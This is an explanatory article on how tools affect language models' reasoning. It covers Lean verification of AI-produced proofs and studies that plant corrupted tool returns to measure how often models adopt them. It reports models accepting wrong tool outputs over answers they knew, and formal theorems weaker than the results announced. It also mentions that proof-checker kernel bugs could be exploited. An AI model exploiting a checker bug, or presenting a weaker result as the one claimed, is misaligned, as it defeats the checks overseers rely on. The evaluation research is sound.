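An instruction or training might correct the fault if it is a habit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried both on GPT-4.1. They instructed the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

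The training used pairs of solutions with the same results. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solution when given the instruction. It then produced the other by rewriting passages of the preferred solution to rely on the code's output and leave out some of the reasoning. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes solutions like the preferred ones more likely relative to solutions like the rewritten ones.

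| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Missing steps | Preferred to the ordinary tool version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| With tools | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| With tools and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| With tools, after training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

The instruction had little effect. Solutions produced with it were preferred to ordinary tool solutions 52.7% of the time, 2.7 points above an even split, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The paper describes the preference for tool solutions as rising from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the 45.6% comes from a comparison with the tool-free version.

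Training worked better. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and they omitted fewer reference steps than even the tool-free solutions. Accuracy barely changed, rising by six problems in 1,000, and the step score fell.

The training may have changed the writing more than the reasoning. The instructions for the rejected passages suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could have learned to avoid such wording. The drop in missing steps suggests that it also wrote out more of the argument. A second manual audit, by readers who did not know which version they were reading, would show whether the added steps justify the answers.

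### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the PyMath comparison on 2026 models. In the closest experiment, *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the large open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without search, web pages and Python. Tools raised its accuracy on all six sets of questions, from 57.8% to 60.1% overall, but the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly without tools and incorrectly with them.

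Each stretch of the model's reasoning was also 60.5% to 89.8% shorter with tools. Total reasoning per question fell on five of the six sets and rose slightly on the sixth. This is consistent with models handing part of their reasoning to tools, but shorter reasoning is not necessarily less sound, because a model that looks up a fact no longer has to reason towards a guess. Pan and colleagues say that the shorter reasoning does not explain why particular answers became wrong, and some answers would change between any two runs.

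They then added an optional call that makes the model look at the image again and reconsider the evidence without tools. Overall accuracy rose to 64.7%, with only about 5% more reasoning text than in the ordinary tool runs. But on one set of questions, a dummy version of the call that returned only a placeholder produced 5.5 of the 7.5 points gained, so the second look can't account for all of the improvement.

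The best evidence about mathematics comes from BrokenArXiv, one of the tests run by Dekoninck and colleagues. The researchers ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to recognise whether the model claims one, without following the mathematics. The models can use Python and the mathematics system SageMath, but not the internet.

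One of the false statements is that some non-commutative finite group with an odd number of elements has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17. (The commuting probability is the chance that two randomly chosen elements give the same product in either order.) A program could check thousands of groups without finding such a group, and infinitely many would remain. A model that treats a search as a proof could get questions like this wrong in either direction.

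On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, sometimes did. On a companion test with numerical answers, GPT-6.1 Sol presented all its wrong answers as guesses. It scored 80.6% across the researchers' current tests, compared with just under 20% for GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the PyMath study.

A current frontier model with an interpreter can therefore distinguish evidence from proof far more reliably than the PyMath results might suggest. It is still unknown whether the interpreter helps or hinders this, because there are no tool-free results to compare with these. Rerunning BrokenArXiv without Python and SageMath would provide that comparison and avoid most of the difficulty of judging whole proofs.

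## If a proof checker accepts the result, does the reasoning still matter?

BrokenArXiv can detect when a model produces a supposed proof of a false statement, but it can't show whether a proof of a true statement is complete. A proof checker can, if someone writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes such a proof as one usually checked by computer down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The major AI results of autumn 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

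### From a statement to a verdict

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts with a theorem that states only `2 = 2`. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof closes any goal without proving it, so a file that contains `sorry` is unfinished.

Lean turns a finished proof into a proof object, a record of every inference. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against a fixed set of rules. Suppose the statement is that the square of every even number is even. The proof takes any even number *n* = 2*k* and has to supply a whole number *m* with *n*² = 2*m*. If it supplies *m* = 2*k*², the kernel accepts the proof, because (2*k*)² = 4*k*² = 2 × 2*k*². The kernel would reject *m* = *k*², because 2 × *k*² doesn't match 4*k*².

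The kernel never receives the reasoning trace. A model may have found *m* by algebra, by guessing or by trying twenty expressions, and its trace may be full of mistakes, but the accepted proof is just as valid. The kernel would reject the numerical searches that replaced proofs in PyMath, because they don't cover every case.

This guarantee depends on the kernel. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that past kernel bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, from which anything follows. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of newly found bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

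The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. On 20 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

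The Lean website defines a prime as a number *n* that is larger than 1 and has no divisor strictly between 1 and *n*. It then proves that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor.

Suppose a model copies this definition but leaves out "larger than 1". The number 1 now counts as prime, because no numbers lie strictly between 1 and 1. The theorem then has a one-line proof, since 1 is "prime" and divides every number. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem no longer establishes anything about prime factors. A comment above the code could still describe it as the original theorem.

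An impossible condition has a similar effect. No triangle has sides of 2, 3 and 6, so any conclusion about such triangles can be proved.

Pure Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's proof establishes that its quantum version exists as a mathematical theory in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, early November 2026) reports that a committee of five experts reviewed the proof and began by comparing its definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

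In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The construction had been right, but it took experts to notice that the first theorem did not establish what OpenAI had announced. The committee regards whether the formal theorem establishes the announced result as the hard question for such problems, because a computer can settle whether the proof is valid.

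In other cases, the formal proof covers only part of a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and around 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would probably assume it did.

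### What the proof rests on

Nobody has to read a whole formal proof to trust it. When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's models had produced, it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. The community certified it within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the four conditions that they checked:

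1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Only the first condition requires mathematical judgement about meaning. Mathlib already contained that work for the Riemann Hypothesis, but the Yang–Mills committee had to do much of it itself.

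An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so someone also has to check which axioms a theorem uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five main theorems in Alpöge's code depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice.

By contrast, Mintpath presents *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution. The code contains no `sorry`, but it adds two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. Even if every checker accepts the code, that shows only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as Mintpath wrote them. If either axiom is slightly stronger than the published result, it may be false, and then the proof doesn't support its conclusion.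 P ≠ NP was still an open problem in late November 2026.

Relying on an unproved premise is fine if the writer makes clear that it is unproved. Another Lean project, *P vs NP* (2026), identifies the premise its result depends on and labels it "UNPROVED".

### What the autumn results show about the systems

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a 3 × 3 grid holding the numbers 1 to 9, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

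There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the new theorem rules out a fast way to calculate the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that for an *n* × *n* grid the number of operations must grow at least like exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds outgrow every fixed power of *n*, because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*) and both proofs have an exponent above 1 on the logarithm. Both bounds are still far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method needs.

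The Lean proofs establish this result, however the models found it. They do not establish P ≠ NP, because a computer can work on the individual bits of a number as well as add and multiply. Gil points out that if P equalled NP, some method that works on bits would have to compute permanents faster than is possible with addition and multiplication alone.

The results are also strong evidence that these systems can find difficult proofs. Lean probably supplied few of the ideas, because it mostly checks proofs, although its automation can fill in small steps. AlphaGeometry's engine, by contrast, can find some proofs alone. Random attempts at a long proof would essentially never pass, so the ideas must have come mainly from the models, the way their harnesses organised the search, and earlier human work.

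The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how hard those contributions are to separate. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in *f* when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.5² = 0.25 for *x*₄ and at most 0.02 for each other bit. The theorem guarantees that some bit always has a fairly large influence. The lower bound depends on the polynomial's degree and how much its values vary, but not on the number of bits. So, on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

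Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research harness, which produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much the harness contributed compared with the model. A Lean certificate can't help to answer that, but a second run with the same model and a plain harness would.

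A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, because he assumes OpenAI had tried it. To judge how reliably a system finds proofs, we would also need a list of the problems it tried and failed to solve.

### Can people read the proofs?

A proof can be certain and still be almost unreadable. OpenAI's October papers included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, as calling the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

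The Aaronson–Ambainis proof was easier to explain. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise it around four main steps and relate each to earlier research. They accept a weaker numerical bound to keep the main ideas clear, and they used Anthropic's public models while preparing the text. Aaronson cites their understanding of the proof, alongside the Lean certificate, as a reason to believe it. A 2019 attempt to prove the conjecture had turned out to be invalid.

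*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code for VP ≠ VNP. No mathematician had read through the proof at that point. The theorem was no less certain as a result, but researchers had to wait longer to learn whether the method works elsewhere, which many of them care about more. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two companies' proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps. It also cites Tom Gur of Cambridge, who regards the work as a powerful tool for studying how hard computations are, though its range still needs study.

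A proof checker also can't check whether a proof properly credits earlier work. Douglas and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. To learn how much of the proof was new, a reader has to compare its argument with that work.

The reasoning in a proof still matters for understanding, reuse and credit, even when it is no longer needed to decide whether the theorem is true. A readable proof does not necessarily show how the result was found. Blanc and colleagues explain in four steps why the theorem holds, but PSI's system may have found its proof in a different way.

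### Checking a figure as the model draws it

Most geometry questions ask for a length or an angle, and few models answer them with a Lean proof. *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the intermediate steps exactly. Its model, Gemini 3 Flash, draws in the geometry program GeoGebra by choosing from 92 commands.

If the model enters a command for the line through A perpendicular to BC, GeoGebra stores the relation as an equation, so the angle is exactly 90°. In an image, an angle of 89° would look the same. After each command, the program returns the new object, an exact measurement or an error message, and the model then chooses its next step. In one problem, the model calculated an angle of 105° when it reasoned from the picture alone. When it built the figure and measured the angle, it got the correct answer, 75°.

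GeoGebra can't check whether the model has drawn the right figure. If a triangle has AB = 5, BC = 3 and a right angle at B, then AC is √34, or about 5.83. If the model puts the right angle at C by mistake, GeoGebra measures AC as exactly 4. The program guarantees what Hu and colleagues call "measurement faithfulness", the accuracy of the measurement, but they had to test "construction fidelity", the correctness of the figure.

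The test covered 256 problems and relied on a separate program that used only the coordinates of the finished figures. Of 13,254 required conditions, 95.9% held. But one wrong condition can spoil a figure, and only 84.0% of the figures met all of their conditions. The other 41 contained at least one error.

The effect on final answers varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Problems | Without GeoGebra | With GeoGebra | Answers gained | Answers lost |
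|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolidGeo-hard (solid figures) | 177 | 59.9% | 76.3% | 36 | 7 |
| GeoSketch | 390 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 26 | 10 |
| Geo3K | 601 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 6 | 23 |
| PGPS9K | 1,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 13 | 53 |

The gains came where the model had trouble picturing or measuring the figure. On the last two tests, it already had a quick way to the answer, and having to draw mostly added chances for error. In a separate comparison on 379 problems, removing only the measuring commands lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.1%, which suggests that the exact values helped the model reach correct answers.

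Each accepted command is valid, but nothing checks the plan that connects the commands, so the model can draw a correct figure and then measure the wrong angle. A measurement also applies only to one figure with particular dimensions, so it can't prove a general theorem.

### When nothing checks the return

Ordinary drawing code gives a weaker guarantee than GeoGebra's commands. Hu and colleagues cite a benchmark, GGBench, in which 79% of the drawing programs ran but only 57% produced geometrically correct results. An interpreter reports an error when code cannot run, but it doesn't check whether a line passes through its intended point.

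Perception tools provide even less of a check on the result. In the earlier example, the depth measured through the open door was wrong, but a door 9 metres away is geometrically possible, so the harness had no basis for rejecting the measurement.

A second depth estimator would help less than a second proof checker. Independent proof checkers apply exact rules to the same proof object, so a disagreement means at least one has a bug. Two depth estimators can differ by a few centimetres without either being faulty, and they can agree on a wrong distance if both measure through the same open door.

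## How can tool accuracy be separated from the model's judgement?

A depth estimator that measures through an open door might report that the door is 9 metres away. Only the model can notice this mistake, for example because the distance is too large for a small room. The system's score therefore depends both on how often the tool is right and on how well the model decides what to believe. A developer who swaps in a better depth estimator can raise the score without changing how the model makes that decision.

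### Four cases and one formula

Suppose a tool's return is itself a possible answer, such as a length in metres. The return is right or wrong, and the model either accepts it or rejects it and gives its own answer. Five numbers describe what happens:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, the share of its returns that are right.
- *p* is the share of right returns that the model accepts.
- *q* is the share of wrong returns that the model accepts.
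- *r* is the model's accuracy after it rejects a right return.
- *s* is the model's accuracy after it rejects a wrong return.

Take 1,000 questions, with *a* = 0.90, *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5.

| Return | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 855 questions, all answered correctly | 45 questions, 27 answered correctly |
| Wrong (100) | 60 questions, none answered correctly | 40 questions, 20 answered correctly |

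The system answers 855 + 27 + 20 = 902 questions correctly, or 90.2%. In general:

accuracy = *a*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*s*

The same formula gives the score for a more accurate tool or a model with better judgement. A model with perfect judgement accepts every correct tool result and rejects every incorrect one (*p* = 1, *q* = 0).

| Tool accuracy | This model | A model that accepts everything | Perfect judgement |
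|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Replacing the tool adds 6.2 points with no change in the model's judgement, while perfect judgement with the old tool would add only 4.8. With the new tool, the model would do better if it accepted everything the tool returned, because it loses about 20 correct answers by rejecting correct returns and gains 4 by rejecting wrong ones.

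The score is also a poor measure of *q*. If the model accepted 30% of wrong returns instead of 60%, its score with the old tool would rise only from 90.2% to 91.7%.

A real system can come close to accepting every answer its tool gives. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a specialised network that classifies the items in a graph. Agreement between the model's answers and the network's rose from 60% to 98% as the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 98% agreement, the combined system's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most 2 percentage points, so the score almost entirely reflects the tool's accuracy.

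*a* also depends on the requests, not only on the tool. In the triangle example at the start, a model that used the wrong formula would get 4 back from a perfectly working interpreter. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) makes the same point about scientific software, where a fault can lie anywhere in the chain from the model's request to the underlying program. To measure the tool's own accuracy, an evaluator has to send it requests known to be correct.

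### Planting wrong returns

*q* is hard to measure when the tool makes few mistakes. A tool that is 98% accurate gives only about 20 wrong returns in 1,000 questions, and an estimate of *q* from 20 cases could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore plant errors in the tool's returns to get more cases.

In an early experiment, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a faulty calculator's result that had a changed digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. Most scores were well below what the models could reach without a calculator. A warning that the tool could be wrong helped a lot. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

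Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject a result, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. GPT-4 was correct 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 79% of the time. Because the set was balanced, each score is the average of *p* and 1 − *q*. A score of 79% could therefore come from accepting every right result and 42% of the wrong ones, or from rejecting every wrong result and 42% of the right ones. The smaller models accepted too many results without a warning and rejected too many with one.

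*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which tested 14 models with three tools. The researchers corrupted only the part of each tool's output that bore on the answer. The adoption rate, which is *q*, is the share of cases in which the model then gave the wrong content as its answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

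| Tool and task | Planted error | Accuracy alone | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 418 factual questions | A real but wrong answer, such as a former chancellor | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent, summaries of 45 documents | One main claim replaced by a false one | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter, 300 calculations | Numbers multiplied or divided by 1.01 to 2, half with the sign reversed | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

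The interpreter results are the most striking because the models could do most of the calculations themselves. Four OpenAI models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and two open-weight models) solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the problems without tools. With a corrupted interpreter, they gave the wrong result on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve. Muse-Glimmer-30B did so on only 4.7%, although it was no better at the calculations, so not all models share this weakness.

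*q* depends heavily on the error. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. Larger numerical errors reduced adoption less, and models still adopted 24.5% of the interpreter's results when the numbers were off by a factor of 2 to 101.

Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the wrong answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The test had only 90 questions with one attempt each, so the differences between the four are weak evidence that any one is better than another. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

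### Right returns that the model rejects

A model can also lose accuracy by trusting its tool too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the example of a geometry problem where the task is to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9.

On the curve, *x*² = 2*y* + 18, so the squared distance is

*x*² + *y*² = *y*² + 2*y* + 18 = (*y* + 1)² + 17

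The smallest value is 17, at *y* = −1. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which its written reasoning had produced.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 runs by open-weight models trained to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of those the model followed its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues label an error "Tool Ignored" when the tool's output was right but the model still answered wrongly. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four test sets.

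That 15% is a share of the failures, so it can't be read as 1 − *p*. In the formula, the loss from ignored returns is *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). For a model that fails on 44% of questions, 15% of the failures is about 7 questions in 100. The figure also leaves out runs where the model was right to reject a return, which can happen often if its code has bugs.

Xu and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining. Their method computes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its code. If the mean is above a threshold, the harness prompts the model to trust the result, and otherwise to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The method suits an interpreter, whose wrong results usually come from wrong code. It would help less with a depth estimator, which can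 fail even when the request is good.

### Is it a mistake to trust a tool that is usually right?

Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time and a model alone is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. On 1,000 questions they will disagree 118 times. The tool will be right in 98 of those cases, the model in 18, and neither in 2. With only these error rates to go on, the model should accept the tool's answer whenever the two disagree, even though this means giving up 18 correct answers.

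If the tool were right only half the time, the two would disagree 550 times and the model would be right in 450 of those cases, so the same habit of accepting the tool's answer would be a bad mistake. Under these assumptions, it is better to trust whichever source is right more often.

In the corrupted runs by Yang and colleagues, the planted errors were far more common than a working interpreter's would ever be, and the standard prompts did not warn the models about them. A high override rate is therefore not enough to prove poor judgement. The models had even better reason to believe the tool in a further test, where the main model answered a four-option question using a subagent's report on a long document it could not see. The override rate was 91.9%, but without the report the models had scored only 40.3%, when guessing gives 25%, so many of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses.

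The instructions matter too. In the calculation test, the prompt told models to use the interpreter. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers in the user's message instead, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the tool. Part of that gap may come from models following the prompt, and part from other differences between the two set-ups.

However, a tool's good record is no reason to accept a product with the wrong sign, because anyone can work out the sign from the two numbers being multiplied. Across all the calculations, models adopted 14.7% of results with a reversed sign and 56.3% of those that kept the sign, so most models were less likely to adopt an impossible result. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 43.8% of the results with a reversed sign.

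A model that doubted a result could have tested the interpreter on a sum it already knew. The harness multiplied every number that a program printed by the same factor, so if it turned 100 into 120, a program that printed 2 + 2 would have returned 4.8 instead of 4.

Models also made little use of stated reliability. Yang and colleagues labelled search results with a reliability of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 and told six models to consider the label. The models adopted 71.5% of the wrong answers at 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. With labels of "low" and "high", the rates were 70.3% and 74.9%, a slightly larger difference. The corrupted results contained no copy of the right answer, so a model that rejected them could only search again or rely on its memory. This is a weaker explanation for errors on unchanging facts that the models could already recall. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika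 as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results.

To test judgement fairly, evaluators would tell the model the tool's true error rate and then plant errors at that rate. They would repeat the test at several rates, since a model with good judgement should accept fewer doubtful results as the tool gets worse. Good judgement also depends on the consequences of an error. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) compares models with the best possible policy, given the evidence so far and what is at stake. Under that policy, a model might check a reliable partner if an error would have serious consequences, but it wouldn't check an unreliable one if the result couldn't change its decision. Of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the best policy, and others had systematic faults.

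### Silent and realistic faults

Tool errors are easiest to notice when the tool reports them. A fault is silent if the call succeeds but returns a wrong result that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted both reported and silent faults in 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and tested six models. The silent faults included numbers changed by 20% to 60% and lists with an item missing.

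Models treated the tool's return as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message, 58.8% of runs with a silent fault, and 26.8% of runs where the call had worked properly. A model that treated every return as a problem would detect 100% of faults, so the 32-point difference between silent faults and working calls is a better measure than the 58.8% of whether models can tell them apart.

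In three pairs of related models, the reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often, but there was no clear difference in how often the two recovered. All six models are now old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

Kraishan's results also show why an evaluator should repeat the fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% after a silent fault. An evaluator with only one fault-free run as the reference could conclude that silent faults had spoiled almost 40% of the tasks, when most of those mismatches are ordinary variation between runs.

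Planted errors can differ from the mistakes real tools make. *RITE* (2026), a test based on online shopping, draws its errors from earlier studies of bad data. The tool may return data that describes a nearly identical item, gives a number from the wrong range or is out of date. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) takes its faults from real incidents in working software. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed, so a test that checks only whether the task succeeded would miss most of these errors.

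An automatic checker can only partly replace the model's judgement. The checker in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults, such as missing fields, that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. It also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. That is a poor estimate of how often real tools fail, because the checker flagged 1.39% of responses in artificial workflows with no faults.

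Evaluators can also study the errors that image-analysis tools make naturally. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-30B answer visual questions with tools for depth, detection, segmentation and reading text. They asked for its best answer just before and just after each tool call. In 309 sampled cases, the model's answer was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). This figure is rough because a model judged whether each tool output was correct, and two rounds of judging disagreed on at least one label in 35% of the cases.

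The 13.9% is far lower than the override rates from planted errors, partly because many natural errors are irrelevant to the question. For example, a box drawn slightly too wide around a mug does not change how many mugs there are. Liu and colleagues planted an error that directly contradicted the picture, telling the model that a detector had found no sign of an object that was clearly in the photograph. The model gave a probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 when the detector's report was correct. An instruction to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the probability only to 0.461.

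A realistic test of a depth tool would therefore use mistakes that depth tools make, such as measuring through an open door, rather than multiplying every distance by a random number.

### Does checking the return help?

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared ways of getting models to check tool outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 31 mathematics problems with tools, and the harness corrupted at most one tool output in each attempt.

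| Policy | Haiku 4.5, one corrupted return | Sonnet 5, one corrupted return |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Both models solved every graded problem when no tool return was corrupted and there was no checking step. With one corrupted return, Haiku's score fell from 100% to 72.4%, and a compulsory review restored it to 100%. Optional checks helped much less, mainly because the models often skipped them. The models checked the result in some way in about 70% of those runs and were nearly always right when they did. Without a check, they were right in only 12 of 31 runs. The compulsory review had a small drawback, since each model challenged a correct return once in 31 problems.

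The samples are small, so Haiku's 100%, which is 28 correct answers out of 28, is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. One asked for the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3. The tool returned 88/5, but Sonnet could work out that the answer was 16. The fault occurred only once, so models could fix it by repeating the call, and they did so in 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with a compulsory review.

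*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) separates these possibilities by running each task with and without corruption, and by distinguishing models that adopt a wrong value unchecked from those that check it and adopt it anyway. Simply trying again worked well when a fault occurred once, but when the fault persisted, models kept adopting wrong answers after checking them. A depth estimator that measures through an open door has a persistent fault, so calling it again will probably return much the same distance.

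General advice in the prompt has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check each result, which made no measurable difference. Yang and colleagues had more success telling the model to investigate any return that conflicted with its own knowledge. On the questions they could compare directly, this instruction lowered adoption by 9.8 points for the interpreter and 4.0 points for search, and barely changed accuracy with correct returns. Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered adoption by 5.3 points, but also lowered accuracy with correct returns by 3.3 points.

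Whether that last trade-off is worthwhile depends on *a*. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the same changes would lose the model about 3.2 points on correct returns and regain at most 0.1 on wrong ones, because only 2% of returns are wrong. This would look like an improvement in an evaluation that reports only the lower adoption rate.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can separate the tool from the model's judgement with five runs on the same questions.

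| Run | Returns | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | Real, in answer to requests written by the evaluator | The tool's accuracy on good requests |
| Model alone | None, with at least three attempts per question | Which questions the model can already answer |
| Both together | Real | The score, the share of questions with a call, and *a* for the model's own requests |
| Correct returns | The right response to each request | *p* and *r* |
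| Corrupted returns | Realistic errors mixed with right returns, at a rate the model knows | *q* and *s* |

The run with correct returns also sets an upper limit on how much a better tool could help. Each return has to answer the request the model sent, because giving the problem's final answer when the model asked for an intermediate result can mislead it, as in the GSM8K experiment.

The evaluator should sort the results by whether the model can answer each question without the tool. If a model would have answered 25 anyway and the tool returns 25, nobody can tell whether it accepted the return. The most useful figures are therefore *p* on questions the model fails alone and *q* on questions it solves alone, which is the override rate. The evaluator should also report the overall *p* and *q*, because the formula uses them. About 100 corrupted returns are enough to estimate *q* to within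 10 points, but *r* may remain uncertain, because a model that accepts 95% of correct returns leaves few rejections to study.

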